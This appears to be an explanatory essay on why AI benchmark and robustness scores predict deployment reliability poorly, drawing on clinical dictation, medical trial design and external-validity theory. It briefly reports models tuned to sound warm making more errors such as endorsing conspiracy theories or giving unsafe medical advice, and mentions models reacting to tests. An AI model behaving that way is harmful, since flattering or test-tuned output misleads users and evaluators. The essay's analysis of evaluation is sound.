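# Why benchmark robustness claims fail to predict how reliable AI systems are in deployment

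## What a robustness claim says and what a deployer needs to know

Developers usually test an AI system on benchmarks before releasing it. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. One might consist of a few thousand recordings with correct transcripts and a rule for counting mistakes. Developers may also claim *robustness*, which is how well performance holds up when inputs or conditions change in a stated way, such as when an engineer adds traffic noise to the recordings. The organisations that put a system to work (its deployers) care more about *reliability*, which is how dependably it does its job over repeated use in its actual setting. A dictation tool is reliable if it gets drug doses right every day for a year in a busy hospital. Benchmark scores and robustness claims often predict reliability poorly.

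### A claim about noisy speech

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026), a product announcement, lists "robust performance in noisy conditions" among the model's features and clinical note-taking among its uses. The main accuracy figure is an average word error rate of 5.2% over 60 languages on the FLEURS benchmark. (Word error rate is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.) The model ranks first on FLEURS and second on a leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The announcement gives no separate figure for noisy recordings.

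A clinic deciding whether to let this model write up its consultations would want to know what recordings it was tested on. *FLEURS* (Conneau, Ma and colleagues, 2022) builds on an earlier machine translation benchmark and has about 12 hours of speech in each of 102 languages. The material is parallel across languages, which makes them easy to compare. In a consultation, though, two people talk over each other, and one of them may be in pain. The clinic's *target population* (the users, inputs and conditions a claim is about) consists of its own doctors and patients speaking into its own microphones. If many of those patients have an accent that is rare in the test recordings, there is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases on which developers built or tested a system and the cases it is later used on.

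"Noisy" is also vague. It could mean traffic, a crying child or a cheap microphone, at any volume, and a system that handles one may fail on another. *REMORA* (2026), a paper on a voice-based memory assistant, found that recognition got steadily worse as noise increased, almost entirely because the system wrote wrong words in place of the right ones, and wrong words are harder to spot than missing ones.

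The scoring rule matters too, because word error rate gives all words about the same weight. As *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) points out, a lost article counts about as much as a changed digit. In the English dictation tests of *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), names made up 183 of 10,776 words. One system did 9.7 points worse on names than on other words, but this added only about 0.2 points to its word error rate.

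A few wrong words in a transcript can matter a great deal to a doctor. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) had clinicians compare machine transcripts of two sets of doctor–patient dialogues with what people said, and label the clinical impact of each discrepancy as none, minimal or significant. Word error rate correlated poorly with these labels. It is a *proxy outcome*, an easily measured substitute for the result people care about, which here is whether the note leads to the right care. Some proxies are much better. Among the voice agents in *EVA-Bench* (2026) that transcribe speech before acting on it, accuracy on key names and codes correlated closely with task completion (0.93).

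Benchmark scores can also understate a system's reliability. Microsoft AI advertises support for speech that mixes Hindi and English. When *REMORA* tested its own transcription model on such speech, the correct transcripts were in Devanagari script but the model wrote in Latin letters, so much of the measured error came from the difference in script.

The claim also leaves out users and repeated runs. Word error rate doesn't measure whether the doctor who reads the draft note catches the mistake before signing. The 5.2% figure is a single average, given without the number of runs or a measure of spread. This is a common problem. In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, the evaluation researcher Anka Reuel reports that almost all the benchmarks in a review of their quality failed to distinguish signal from noise. Microsoft AI is also not alone in relying on one headline figure, although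 *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), which compares more than 60 speech recognition models on 11 datasets, treats it as established that neither one dataset nor one metric is enough.

The clinic wants to know how many of every thousand notes from its own rooms still contain an error that affects care after the doctor has read them.

### The deployment gap

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, supply a convenient notation. Write R_B for a system's performance on the benchmark and R_D for its performance in deployment. Then

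deployment gap = R_D − R_B

with both measured on the same scale. If higher is better, a negative gap means that the system does worse in the field than on the test, much as a treatment's effectiveness in ordinary practice can fall short of its efficacy under controlled conditions. (With an error rate the sign flips.)

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) came close to measuring such a gap in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*. They matched each question in MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing examination, to ten cases from a large hospital's records in which the physician's notes centered on the same drug or diagnosis. They then compared the accuracy of seven language models on the questions and on the cases.

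| Model | MedQA | Patient records | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | −0.43 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | −0.24 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | −0.06 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | −0.25 |

These models are now old, and the comparison is imperfect because MedQA offers answer options, unlike a patient's record, and GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes. Nobody used the answers to treat patients, so the third column is only a proxy for R_D. Still, every gap is negative, and the gaps range in size from 6 to 43 points, so a deployer could not have corrected for them by subtracting a fixed amount from the benchmark score.

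### Level, ranking and direction

A benchmark might support three predictions about performance in the field. The first is how well a system will perform, which a deployer needs to know to decide whether to use any system at all. The second is how systems will rank, which matters for choosing between products. The third is whether a new version that scores higher on the benchmark will also perform better in the field, which matters for deciding whether to accept an update.

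A benchmark can be badly wrong about level and still right about ranking. For two systems f and g, the definition of the gap gives

R_D(f) − R_D(g) = [R_B(f) − R_B(g)] + [gap(f) − gap(g)]

If both systems lose the same amount outside the test, the last bracket is zero and their order stays the same, however large the loss. The order reverses when the system with the higher test score loses more than the other by a margin larger than its lead. GPT-4 led Llama 3 by 17 points on MedQA but lost 37 points more outside the test, so it finished 20 points behind. The same arithmetic applies to direction, with the new version of a system as f and the old one as g.

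Rankings sometimes carry over to a new test even when scores fall, but not always. In one track of an agent competition described in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), teams' scores fell by 11.3 points on average between the public and private tests, but the two rankings correlated. The 20 teams had only eight distinct public scores, however, so many were tied and had no distinct rank to keep. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), models typically shifted six or seven places between commonsense benchmarks and downstream tasks, and the top three on the benchmark seldom matched the top three on the tasks. Several of those models date from 2022 and 2023, so the exact numbers may not hold for current systems.

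*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on all three predictions from a single study design. Researchers usually run benchmarks through an API, which lets one program call another, while the public types into a chat window. Wang and colleagues sent the same questions from nine benchmarks to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems both ways, five times each.

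The level of accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower in the chat window on average. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.96 on a knowledge benchmark where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%. The equation predicts this, because small differences in the gap can change the order of systems with similar scores. The direction of a comparison also reversed on the social-bias test BBQ, where GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lost to it in the chat window (90.8% to 93.9%).

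The result on direction is the least certain. BBQ had 200 questions in this study, so a lead of 1.3 points is fewer than three questions, and "Instant" and "Thinking" are different kinds of product as well as different versions. Wang and colleagues also could not confirm that the same underlying model served both channels. But they kept the questions and scoring the same and involved no real users, so a deployer should probably expect larger differences than these.

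### Three kinds of validity

A study has *internal validity* if it supports its conclusion about the cases it studied. Wang and colleagues protected this by submitting each question through both channels within seconds of each other, so that a model update could not explain a difference between the channels.

*External validity* is whether a study's conclusion holds for other people, places, times or versions. A study can have internal validity without it. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model did well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of patients.

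*Construct validity* is whether a score measures what it is meant to measure. Reuel's example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which developers report as a measure of "graduate-level reasoning". Reuel doubts that it measures this, because it covers three subjects and a model may pick the right option without reasoning. Similarly, *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that models can solve some medical datasets of cases with images from the text alone, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can read a scan.

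### The "evaluation gap" and what to do about it

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. It gives three reasons for the gap: many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to measure; even a sound score does not by itself predict behaviour in use, which depends on who uses the system and how; and no test before release can reveal every way a system might fail.

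Two of their examples come from studies of behaviour outside the usual benchmarks. In one, language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. This was a failure of ranking, in the terms used above, because the scores did not distinguish the worse models from the better ones. In the other, a study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong scores gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. Bengio and colleagues do not say how often, so the example shows that such failures happen but not how large the gap is. The 28 deployments that Mondal and Bhardwaj collected have a similar limit. They chose cases in which benchmark results did not match usefulness, so their collection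 cannot show how common such failures are.

Researchers disagree about the remedy. In *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues argue that benchmarks should be used only to find candidate models, never to justify deployment. To justify deployment, they want more prospective studies, which follow a system through actual use. They note that many health AI systems with strong accuracy on past data have failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark scores have brought clinical benefits.

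Alaa and colleagues have more faith in benchmarks. They accept that MedQA predicts poorly, and conclude that the field should validate its benchmarks the way psychologists validate a depression questionnaire. Hospitals could test public benchmarks against their own records and publish how well each one predicts, without releasing patient data. They point out that most researchers have no health system in which to test a model. Reuel also calls the current tools broken but fixable. Some evidence suggests that repairs can work. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026), a study of 4,576 models, found that reweighting existing benchmarks made their rankings agree better with a separate preference-based ranking, and that the new weights carried over to much larger models. But a preference ranking is a proxy for usefulness, and a better ranking does not show how reliable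 any one model is.

Raman and colleagues estimated how much a better benchmark could achieve, using a randomised trial in which members of the public used chatbots to identify a medical condition. The models alone named the right condition 95% of the time when given the full case in a doctor's words. Accuracy fell to 83% with patients' own wording, and to 64% with a back-and-forth conversation. A benchmark could include both of those changes. When real people had to reach the answer with a chatbot's help, accuracy was 34%. Raman and colleagues attribute the last 30 points, about half the total drop, to things no benchmark can observe, chiefly what people do with the advice. This is a rough estimate from a single trial, and the 30 points are a remainder, so they also include anything the earlier steps failed to imitate.

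Zhang and colleagues have the stronger argument about the level of performance, at least where people stand between the system and the result. Their proposal to use benchmarks to find candidates is weaker than it looks, because it requires a benchmark to rank systems in roughly the right order. A hospital that had shortlisted the top three models on MedQA would have dropped Llama 3 and Chimera Llama, the two that did best on its patients' records. A shortlist might also have excluded the systems with modest scores and real clinical benefits. Even shortlisting therefore seems to require some validation of the kind Alaa and colleagues want.

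How much a robustness claim can help a deployer depends on what causes the gap between benchmark results and reliability in use. The gap has five main causes: inputs in use differ from the test inputs; developers, attackers and models react to the test; averages hide variation; scoring rules miss the outcome; and the people who use the system affect how reliable it is.

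## Explanatory and pragmatic trials

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar gap for decades. A drug can do well in a randomised trial, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance, and then disappoint in ordinary clinics. In *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutical trials*, the statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch (1967) traced part of the problem to how trials were planned. They argued that most trials were "inadequately formulated" because researchers had not decided whether they wanted to understand a treatment or to choose between treatments.

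An *explanatory trial* tests whether a treatment can work under controlled conditions (its *efficacy*), while a *pragmatic trial* tests whether it does work in ordinary practice (its *effectiveness*). The vocabulary took time to settle. *The differences and overlaps between ‘explanatory’ and ‘pragmatic’ controlled trials*, by Glasziou, Matthews and colleagues, includes a table of rival terms showing that the epidemiologist Archie Cochrane used "effectiveness" in 1972 for roughly what others now call efficacy. Schwartz and Lellouch thought researchers usually took the explanatory approach out of habit, even when they wanted to guide doctors' choices.

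### A drug before radiotherapy

Their main example is a drug that may make tumours more sensitive to radiation. Patients take it for 30 days before starting radiotherapy. The right comparison group depends on what the researchers want to know.

If the researchers want to understand the drug, the comparison patients should also wait 30 days, without active treatment, so that both groups start radiotherapy on the same day and differ only in the drug. But if they want to choose a treatment, the comparison patients should start radiotherapy immediately, because no doctor would delay it without a reason.

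Let d be the benefit of the drug when the timing is equal, and c the harm done by a 30-day delay. Then

explanatory result = d

pragmatic result = d − c

Suppose the drug raises survival by 5 percentage points and the delay lowers it by 8. The explanatory trial would show a gain of 5 points, and the pragmatic trial would show a loss of 3. Both results would be correct. The drug works, but patients are better off without it because the delay does more harm than the drug does good.

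Schwartz and Lellouch observed that each design always solves its own problem but solves the other only for some results. Assuming that delay never helps, the equations show which results those are. If the explanatory trial finds no benefit, the drug can't be worth waiting for, which also solves the practical problem. If the pragmatic trial finds a benefit, the drug must work. But if the explanatory trial finds a benefit, the practical choice remains open. Similarly, when a test of an AI system is easier than the job, a bad score should worry a deployer more than a good score should reassure them.

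*Attitudes in clinical trials* (Armitage, 1998) describes how a trial's aim also affects the choice of patients and outcomes. For an explanatory trial, researchers may select patients who can follow a strict regimen, and may measure a biological outcome such as tumour shrinkage. For a pragmatic trial, they accept a more mixed group, let doctors adapt the treatment, and measure survival or relief of symptoms.

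Researchers who take the explanatory view may leave patients who stop taking the drug out of the analysis, because they consider them unsuitable for the treatment. Those who take the pragmatic view keep all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, because stopping is part of what happens when doctors prescribe the drug. This approach, called *intention-to-treat* analysis, is now standard even in explanatory trials. Zwarenstein gives one reason in *‘Pragmatic’ and ‘explanatory’ attitudes to randomised trials*. The original results of a trial of the heart drug anturane left out a number of patients, and the benefit was no longer statistically significant when a reanalysis included them.

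Schwartz and Lellouch even wanted different statistics. A conventional significance test guards against announcing a difference that does not exist. But a doctor choosing between two equally good treatments loses nothing by picking either, so they proposed that a pragmatic trial should guard only against recommending the worse one. Suppose researchers pick whichever treatment has the better average. With n patients in each group, a true difference δ and a standard deviation σ within each group, the chance of picking the wrong treatment is approximately

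γ = Φ(−(δ/σ) × √(n/2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Keeping γ at 5% takes about a third as many patients as a conventional trial with a 5% significance level and 80% power. Trialists seem never to have adopted the idea, according to Zwarenstein, and Armitage considers it too simple, since doctors rarely change treatments because of a difference that may be due to chance. People who buy whichever AI system tops a leaderboard follow much the same rule, often without knowing γ.

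### The nine domains of PRECIS-2

Few trials are purely explanatory or purely pragmatic, so a group of 25 trialists and methodologists developed PRECIS, a tool published in 2009 for placing a trial's design on a continuum between the two. *The PRECIS-2 tool* (Loudon, Treweek and colleagues, 2015) revised it. A research team states its aim, makes its design choices, scores them in nine domains, and checks whether the scores fit the aim. The scale runs from 1 (very explanatory) through 3 (equally explanatory and pragmatic) to 5 (very pragmatic).

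Three domains concern who takes part and where:

- **Eligibility** is how closely the participants resemble the people who would get the treatment in usual care. A South African trial that accepted everyone aged 15 or over with suspected asthma scores 5. A trial in Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that family doctors usually diagnose, scores 2, partly because a senior hospital specialist had to confirm each case.
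- **Recruitment** is how much extra effort researchers make to find participants. A British asthma trial that posted questionnaires to patients scored 2, then 3 once it also recruited people at clinic visits.
- **Setting** is how far the place differs from the usual one. A trial of treatments for shoulder pain at a single US army medical centre scores 2.

Three more concern the treatment:

- **Organisation** covers staff, training and equipment. A trial of gentler ventilation for patients with lung failure used academic centres, extra staff and extra equipment, and scores 1. Its result later proved hard to bring into routine practice.
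- **Flexibility of delivery** is how much freedom the people giving the treatment have. A trial of a drug infusion during caesarean sections, with detailed instructions for other treatments and for complications, scores 2.
- **Flexibility of adherence** is how hard researchers push participants to stick to the treatment. Removing patients who miss two therapy sessions in a row would lower the score.

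The last three concern the data:

- **Follow-up** is how intensively researchers monitor participants. A trial in vascular surgery with 72 hours of heart monitoring and extra blood tests scores 1.
- **Primary outcome** is how much the main result matters to participants. In a trial of fall prevention, the number of falls scores high and bone density scores low.
- **Primary analysis** is how much of the data researchers include. Intention-to-treat analysis scores 5, while a comparison of two cholesterol drugs that excluded patients who did not take their tablets scores 2.

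These scores depend on judgement. The 19 raters who scored 15 trial protocols during the tool's development generally agreed well. But *Informing real-world practice with real-world evidence*, by Neta and Johnson, reports large differences in how raters scored five pragmatic trials, even after shared training. Some of these raters understood "usual care" differently.

### Scoring a robustness benchmark

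PRECIS-2 was not made for software, so the scores below are only an illustration. They rate an invented but typical robustness benchmark for speech recognition. Volunteers read sentences aloud, curators discard unclear recordings, and engineers add traffic noise at fixed volumes. The developer's staff configure the system. It transcribes each recording once, and a program calculates the word error rate. The system is intended for writing up consultations in a clinic.

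For comparison, the table includes the scores that the University of Aberdeen's *PRECIS-2 toolkit* gives to a British trial of ibuprofen, paracetamol and steam for respiratory infections.

| Domain | Infection trial | Benchmark | Reason for the benchmark's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eligibility | 5 | 1 | Curators removed the recordings that a clinic would have to deal with |
| Recruitment | 5 | 1 | Volunteers read sentences on request; patients come because they are ill |
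| Setting | 5 | 1 | One laboratory, with noise added by computer |
| Organisation | 3 | 1 | Experts configure the system |
| Flexibility of delivery | 5 | 1 | The procedure is fixed, and nobody can repeat a sentence or move the microphone |
| Flexibility of adherence | 5 | blank | No user is present to accept, ignore or correct the transcript |
| Follow-up | 2 | 1 | A program checks every word of a single run, and then the test ends |
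| Primary outcome | 5 | 1 | Word error rate is a proxy for correct notes and care |
| Primary analysis | 5 | 5 | Every recording counts, as long as an empty transcript counts as an error |

Another rater might give a few 2s, but the benchmark would probably stay near the explanatory end. Medical trials tend to score higher. *How Pragmatic Are Sarcopenia Intervention Studies?*, a review of 54 trials for age-related muscle loss, found an average score of 2.93 across the nine domains plus a tenth for the comparison group. Eligibility scored lowest, at 2.28, so medical trials also use selected participants, as AI benchmarks do.

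The blank entry for adherence is probably the most important one in the table. Loudon and colleagues recommend leaving adherence blank for some surgical trials, because a patient on the operating table can't decline to follow the treatment. But a doctor can ignore a draft note or sign it unread. The chatbot trial that Raman and colleagues analysed suggests that a lot can depend on such choices.

The score of 5 for primary analysis also holds only if the developer includes recordings on which the system crashed or returned nothing. Dropping them would give the benchmark the same problem as the anturane trial.

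The test is still a good explanatory experiment. The engineers can play the same recording with and without noise, so they know that the noise caused any difference in errors. But it is a mistake to offer the result to a clinic as if it came from a pragmatic trial. Developers could easily raise some of the low scores by using recordings from real consultations, including the unclear ones, and letting a clinic's own staff set up the system. The score left blank can't be filled in without users.

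A label such as "real-world" doesn't guarantee that a benchmark reflects deployment either. Neta and Johnson cite a review of drug trials that their investigators had called pragmatic. More than a third of the trials used a placebo, tested a medicine before it was licensed, or took place at a single site. A deployer would do better to check a benchmark against each domain than to trust its name.

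### How much an effect can shrink

In *Understanding the Gap Between Efficacy in Randomized Controlled Trials and Effectiveness in Real-World Use*, Carls, Tuttle and colleagues (2017) studied GLP-1 receptor agonists, diabetes drugs that lower blood sugar. They used US insurance claims and medical records to find 221 patients who had started one of these drugs and resembled the participants in earlier trials. The outcome was HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous few months.

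In seven randomised trials, HbA1c fell by an average of 1.30 percentage points. Among the 221 patients in ordinary care, it fell by 0.52 points after a year, which is 60% less. Carls and colleagues attributed about three quarters of the gap between the expected and actual fall in ordinary care to patients not taking the drug regularly. Adherence is the PRECIS-2 domain that the benchmark does not cover.

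This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. The 221 patients were not randomly assigned, and the figures are changes from patients' own earlier readings, not adjusted for changes in a control group. HbA1c is also a proxy outcome, but it is the same measurement in both settings, as the definition of a deployment gap requires.

Moving to ordinary practice doesn't always make a treatment look worse. Zwarenstein compares two trials, both reported in 1986, that gave heart attack patients streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots. The more explanatory one, ISAM, had about 1,700 patients in specialist hospitals, used a placebo, and excluded people over 75 and those who arrived more than six hours after their symptoms began. It found a benefit on an enzyme measure of heart damage but no statistically significant difference in deaths.

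The more pragmatic trial, GISSI, enrolled 11,806 patients in 176 Italian coronary care units, over 90% of the country's total. It used no placebo and excluded patients only if they arrived after more than 12 hours or had a medical reason not to take the drug. Within 21 days, 10.7% of the patients on streptokinase died, against 13% of the others, which is about one death prevented for every 43 patients treated. Simple entry rules and light data collection made it feasible to enroll about seven times as many patients as ISAM, enough to detect an effect that ISAM was too small to confirm. The two trials show that a realistic study can give a clearer answer than a tightly controlled one, though they don't show that the drug worked better in ordinary care.

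### Whether one trial can serve both aims

Schwartz and Lellouch called the two aims "radically different" problems, and their radiotherapy example supports this. The comparison patients either wait 30 days or start radiotherapy immediately, so a two-group trial can't measure both d and d − c. But Schwartz and Lellouch also conceded that most real problems have both explanatory and pragmatic elements. Armitage goes further and expects the two attitudes to compete in almost any trial, because researchers want to learn about both biology and treatment strategy.

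Glasziou and colleagues divide the cases into three categories. In the first, the aims align, since a large sample helps with both. In the second, a compromise is possible. For example, a trial of a cholesterol drug stayed simple for most of its 9,000 patients, while 400 had detailed measurements of their neck arteries. In the third, which they argue is rare, the aims are incompatible, as with the radiotherapy drug. Even then, researchers could run three groups: immediate radiotherapy, delayed radiotherapy, and the drug followed by radiotherapy.

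Their category of alignment is probably too generous. One of their examples is a run-in period, when researchers check before the main trial whether patients tolerate the treatment and take it as instructed. Glasziou and colleagues accept this for the pragmatic part of a study too. But if researchers then exclude the patients who don't take the treatment, Loudon and colleagues would lower the adherence score. A possible reason, based on the diabetes figures, is that patients who fail a run-in may account for much of the difference between efficacy and effectiveness.

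The three-group design also has a practical problem, because it would leave some cancer patients without active treatment for a month purely to isolate the effect of a drug. Armitage points out that ethical and financial constraints allow only very small trials of regimens that no doctor would seriously consider using.

Statistics offers another way to get both answers. Suppose that a share p of patients would take the drug if assigned to it, and that assignment makes no difference to the outcome of the rest. The non-takers then cancel out when researchers subtract one group from the other, which leaves

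intention-to-treat effect = p × effect among those who take the drug

If 70% of patients assigned a treatment take it and the overall benefit is 7 points, the benefit among takers is 7 ÷ 0.7 = 10 points. One pragmatic trial can thus estimate both effectiveness (7 points) and efficacy (10 points). Armitage warns that the assumption that non-takers gain nothing is more plausible for death than for symptoms, which may depend on how patients feel about their treatment. Adherence is also rarely all or nothing.

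Glasziou and colleagues seem right about most design choices, but Schwartz and Lellouch seem right about the comparison group, where a compromise may answer neither the explanatory nor the pragmatic question. AI researchers can answer both more easily than cancer researchers can. A hospital can record consultations during ordinary use and later run controlled tests on a sample of the recordings, with and without added noise, and this doesn't delay any patient's treatment.

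### Where the medical analogy is weak

Efficacy and effectiveness are differences in outcome between patients who get a treatment and patients who get something else. A benchmark usually has no comparison group, so R_B and R_D, the scores on the benchmark and in deployment, measure only the system's own performance. A lower score in deployment does not necessarily mean a smaller benefit. Suppose a dictation tool makes a serious error in 5% of notes on the test and in 12% in a noisy clinic, while a human typist working in the same rooms makes one in 15% of notes. The tool's error rate is 7 points higher in the clinic than on the test, but the clinic is still better off with the tool. Equally, a tool that performs as well in deployment as on the benchmark may be useless if the staff do just as well without it.

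Robustness benchmarks compare clean inputs with noisy ones, or one system with another. PRECIS-2 assumes a trial with two groups, one of which gets usual care. Pragmatic trials of AI tools can include the usual-care group that benchmarks lack.

"Usual care" is also hard to translate to AI. Doctors had long-established ways of treating heart attacks when GISSI began, but the staff of a clinic that has just bought a dictation tool may still be working out how to use it. *Designing provider-focused implementation trials with purpose and intent* adapts all nine domains for trials in which the participants are healthcare professionals. A version for AI would need to specify who uses the system, for which tasks, and how much its output is checked.

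Software also changes faster than drugs do. Streptokinase stayed the same throughout GISSI, but a vendor can replace the model behind a product overnight and keep the name. The results of a year-long trial may therefore describe a version that is no longer sold. Neta and Johnson see a related problem in medicine, where hospitals adapt a treatment during a trial and PRECIS-2 scores alone can't capture what they changed.

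One response is to test a policy instead of a version. Armitage describes the treatments in a pragmatic trial as "strategies", and a clinic could likewise compare its current practice with a strategy of using whatever version the vendor supplies, including updates. That would show whether the policy improved results during the trial, but not which updates helped or did harm. It would predict the next year's results only if the next year's versions behaved much like those tested.

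## When a result carries over to a new setting

Clinic staff who read that a dictation tool succeeded in another hospital have to decide whether to expect the same result. Social scientists have argued about this kind of inference for more than sixty years. Most of their examples come from teaching, job training and laboratory psychology, but the arguments apply to benchmark scores with few changes.

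### Threats to validity

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley shaped the debate with *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* in 1963. They listed "threats" to internal and external validity, meaning ways a conclusion can be wrong. For example, a test before a lesson may make pupils pay more attention to it, so the lesson may work less well in schools that skip the test.

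Thomas Cook and Campbell revised the scheme in 1979, making construct validity a separate category and describing the main threats to external validity as interactions. A treatment may work only for the kind of people who took part in the study, or only in the kind of place or period in which it was tested.

Researchers can't tell from a list of threats when a result will carry over to a new setting. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complain that the literature consists mostly of threats and has few "licensing assumptions", meaning conditions under which a result does carry over. They suspect that threats are safer to cite, because listing them looks prudent while spelling out an assumption invites criticism. Researchers therefore "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Similarly, a clinic that buys software on the strength of a benchmark score assumes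 that its own recordings resemble the test recordings, usually without anyone having said so.

### Mook's defence of artificial experiments

By the early 1980s, critics were dismissing many psychology experiments because the participants were unrepresentative and the laboratory was artificial. *External validity is more than skin deep*, a 1982 reply, argued that a laboratory's outward resemblance to everyday life matters less than the meaning participants give to their situation and actions, and that whether results generalise is an empirical question. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, in 1999 Craig Anderson and colleagues compared laboratory and field research on 38 topics and found a lot of agreement. But agreement across many topics doesn't show that any particular finding will carry over.

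The psychologist Douglas Mook gave a more radical reply in 1983. He argued that researchers often don't intend to generalise from the laboratory to the world, so it makes no sense to fault them for failing to do so. They may want to know whether something can happen, even if it rarely does. They may be testing a theory that predicts what should happen in the laboratory. Or they may show how strong an effect is by producing it under conditions that should have prevented it.

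One of Mook's examples is Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys. Harlow gave them two artificial mothers, a bare wire one that supplied milk and a cloth-covered one that did not, and they clung to the cloth one. No monkey in the wild faces this choice, but the result still counted against the theory that infants become attached to their mothers because their mothers feed them.

Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1983), in *Beyond External Validity*, took a similar view of consumer research. They considered external validity relatively unimportant when the aim is to test a theory, and treated it as a matter of whether research can be applied. On this view, the theory generalises and the experiment only tests it. Mook's argument therefore doesn't help someone predict what will happen in a particular shop or hospital unless a well-tested theory covers that place.

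### Support factors

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that even trials meant to guide practice prove less than people think. As *Randomised trials in context* summarises her position, a successful trial is good evidence that the treatment helped some of the participants. A doctor or minister needs to know whether it will help some people in the target population, and that requires evidence beyond the trial.

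In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), the economist Angus Deaton and Cartwright explain what kind of evidence is missing. They observe that causes rarely work alone. A television left on can burn a house down, but only with other conditions, such as faulty wiring and flammable material, which they call *support factors*. The average effect of a treatment depends on how common its support factors are, so it will be the same in two populations only if the support factors have the same net influence in both.

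Their main example is conditional cash transfers, which pay poor families who send their children to school or take them to a clinic. These programmes need parents who want the money and don't strongly object to schooling, and schools and clinics within reach. Many countries meet these conditions, so the programmes have worked in many places. But the size of the effect varies widely. In 29 estimates, the change in school attendance ranged from −8 to +38 percentage points, and all but four estimates were positive.

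Deaton and Cartwright also doubt that repeating a trial can establish whether its result will carry over to a new setting. They borrow Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken that expects food from the farmer every morning because it has always come, until the farmer wrings its neck at Christmas. The chicken needed to know why the farmer was feeding it, which it could not have learned from more mornings of being fed. For the same reason, they think it is unhelpful to demand "external validity" of a trial, because that treats a result as useless unless it holds elsewhere. A result that fails to repeat can be informative if researchers find out which support factor was missing.

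Medical writers have reached similar conclusions. *When randomization is not enough* applies Cartwright's ideas to β-blockers, heart drugs with conflicting trial results. It argues that the drugs' effect on the body is stable, but whether patients benefit depends on the rest of their care. Rothwell (2006), in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, points out that judging whether a trial applies to a group of patients takes clinical rather than statistical expertise, because the answer depends on details of the disease and how doctors usually manage it.

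For a dictation tool, the support factors might include a decent microphone and a doctor with time to read the draft.

### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim agree that carrying a result over requires knowledge of both settings, but they think researchers can state that knowledge exactly and calculate with it. Epidemiologists now distinguish two versions of the problem. *Transporting* uses *generalisability* for moving from a sample to the wider population it came from, and *transportability* for moving to a population that is partly or wholly separate. A clinic that relies on a public benchmark usually has a transportability problem, because none of the test recordings came from its rooms.

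Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles that estimates the effect of a treatment in each age group. Officials in New York, where people are older on average, want to know what the treatment would do there. If the effect at a given age is the same in both cities, then

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over all z

Here y is the outcome, z is the age group, and do(x) means that researchers set the treatment to x instead of letting people choose it. The asterisk stands for New York. The formula weights the result for each age group in Los Angeles by that group's share of New York's population, then adds up the weighted results.

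Demographers have used this arithmetic for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim add a way to find out when it is legitimate. Researchers draw a diagram of what causes what and mark every place where the two populations might differ. They then apply a set of rules to determine whether the result can carry over and which formula to use. If they leave a variable unmarked, they are assuming that the mechanism behind it is the same in both populations, and critics can see that assumption in the diagram and object to it.

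The formula can also forecast a system's score. Let x be the decision to run the system, y a correct answer, and z the type of case. Suppose there are only two types.

| Type of case | Accuracy | Share of benchmark | Share of deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 95% | 80% | 40% |
| Hard | 60% | 20% | 60% |

The two scores are then

benchmark: 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 76 + 12 = 88%

deployment: 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 60 = 38 + 36 = 74%

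The deployment gap is −14 points, even though the system is exactly as good at each type of case as it was on the test.

A different mix of easy and hard cases can also change which system is best. Suppose a second system gets 85% of easy cases right and 80% of hard ones. It scores 84% on the benchmark, 4 points below the first system, but 82% in deployment, 8 points above it. A clinic that knew each system's accuracy on easy and hard cases, and had counted its own hard cases, could have predicted this without running either system.

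### Where the correction fails

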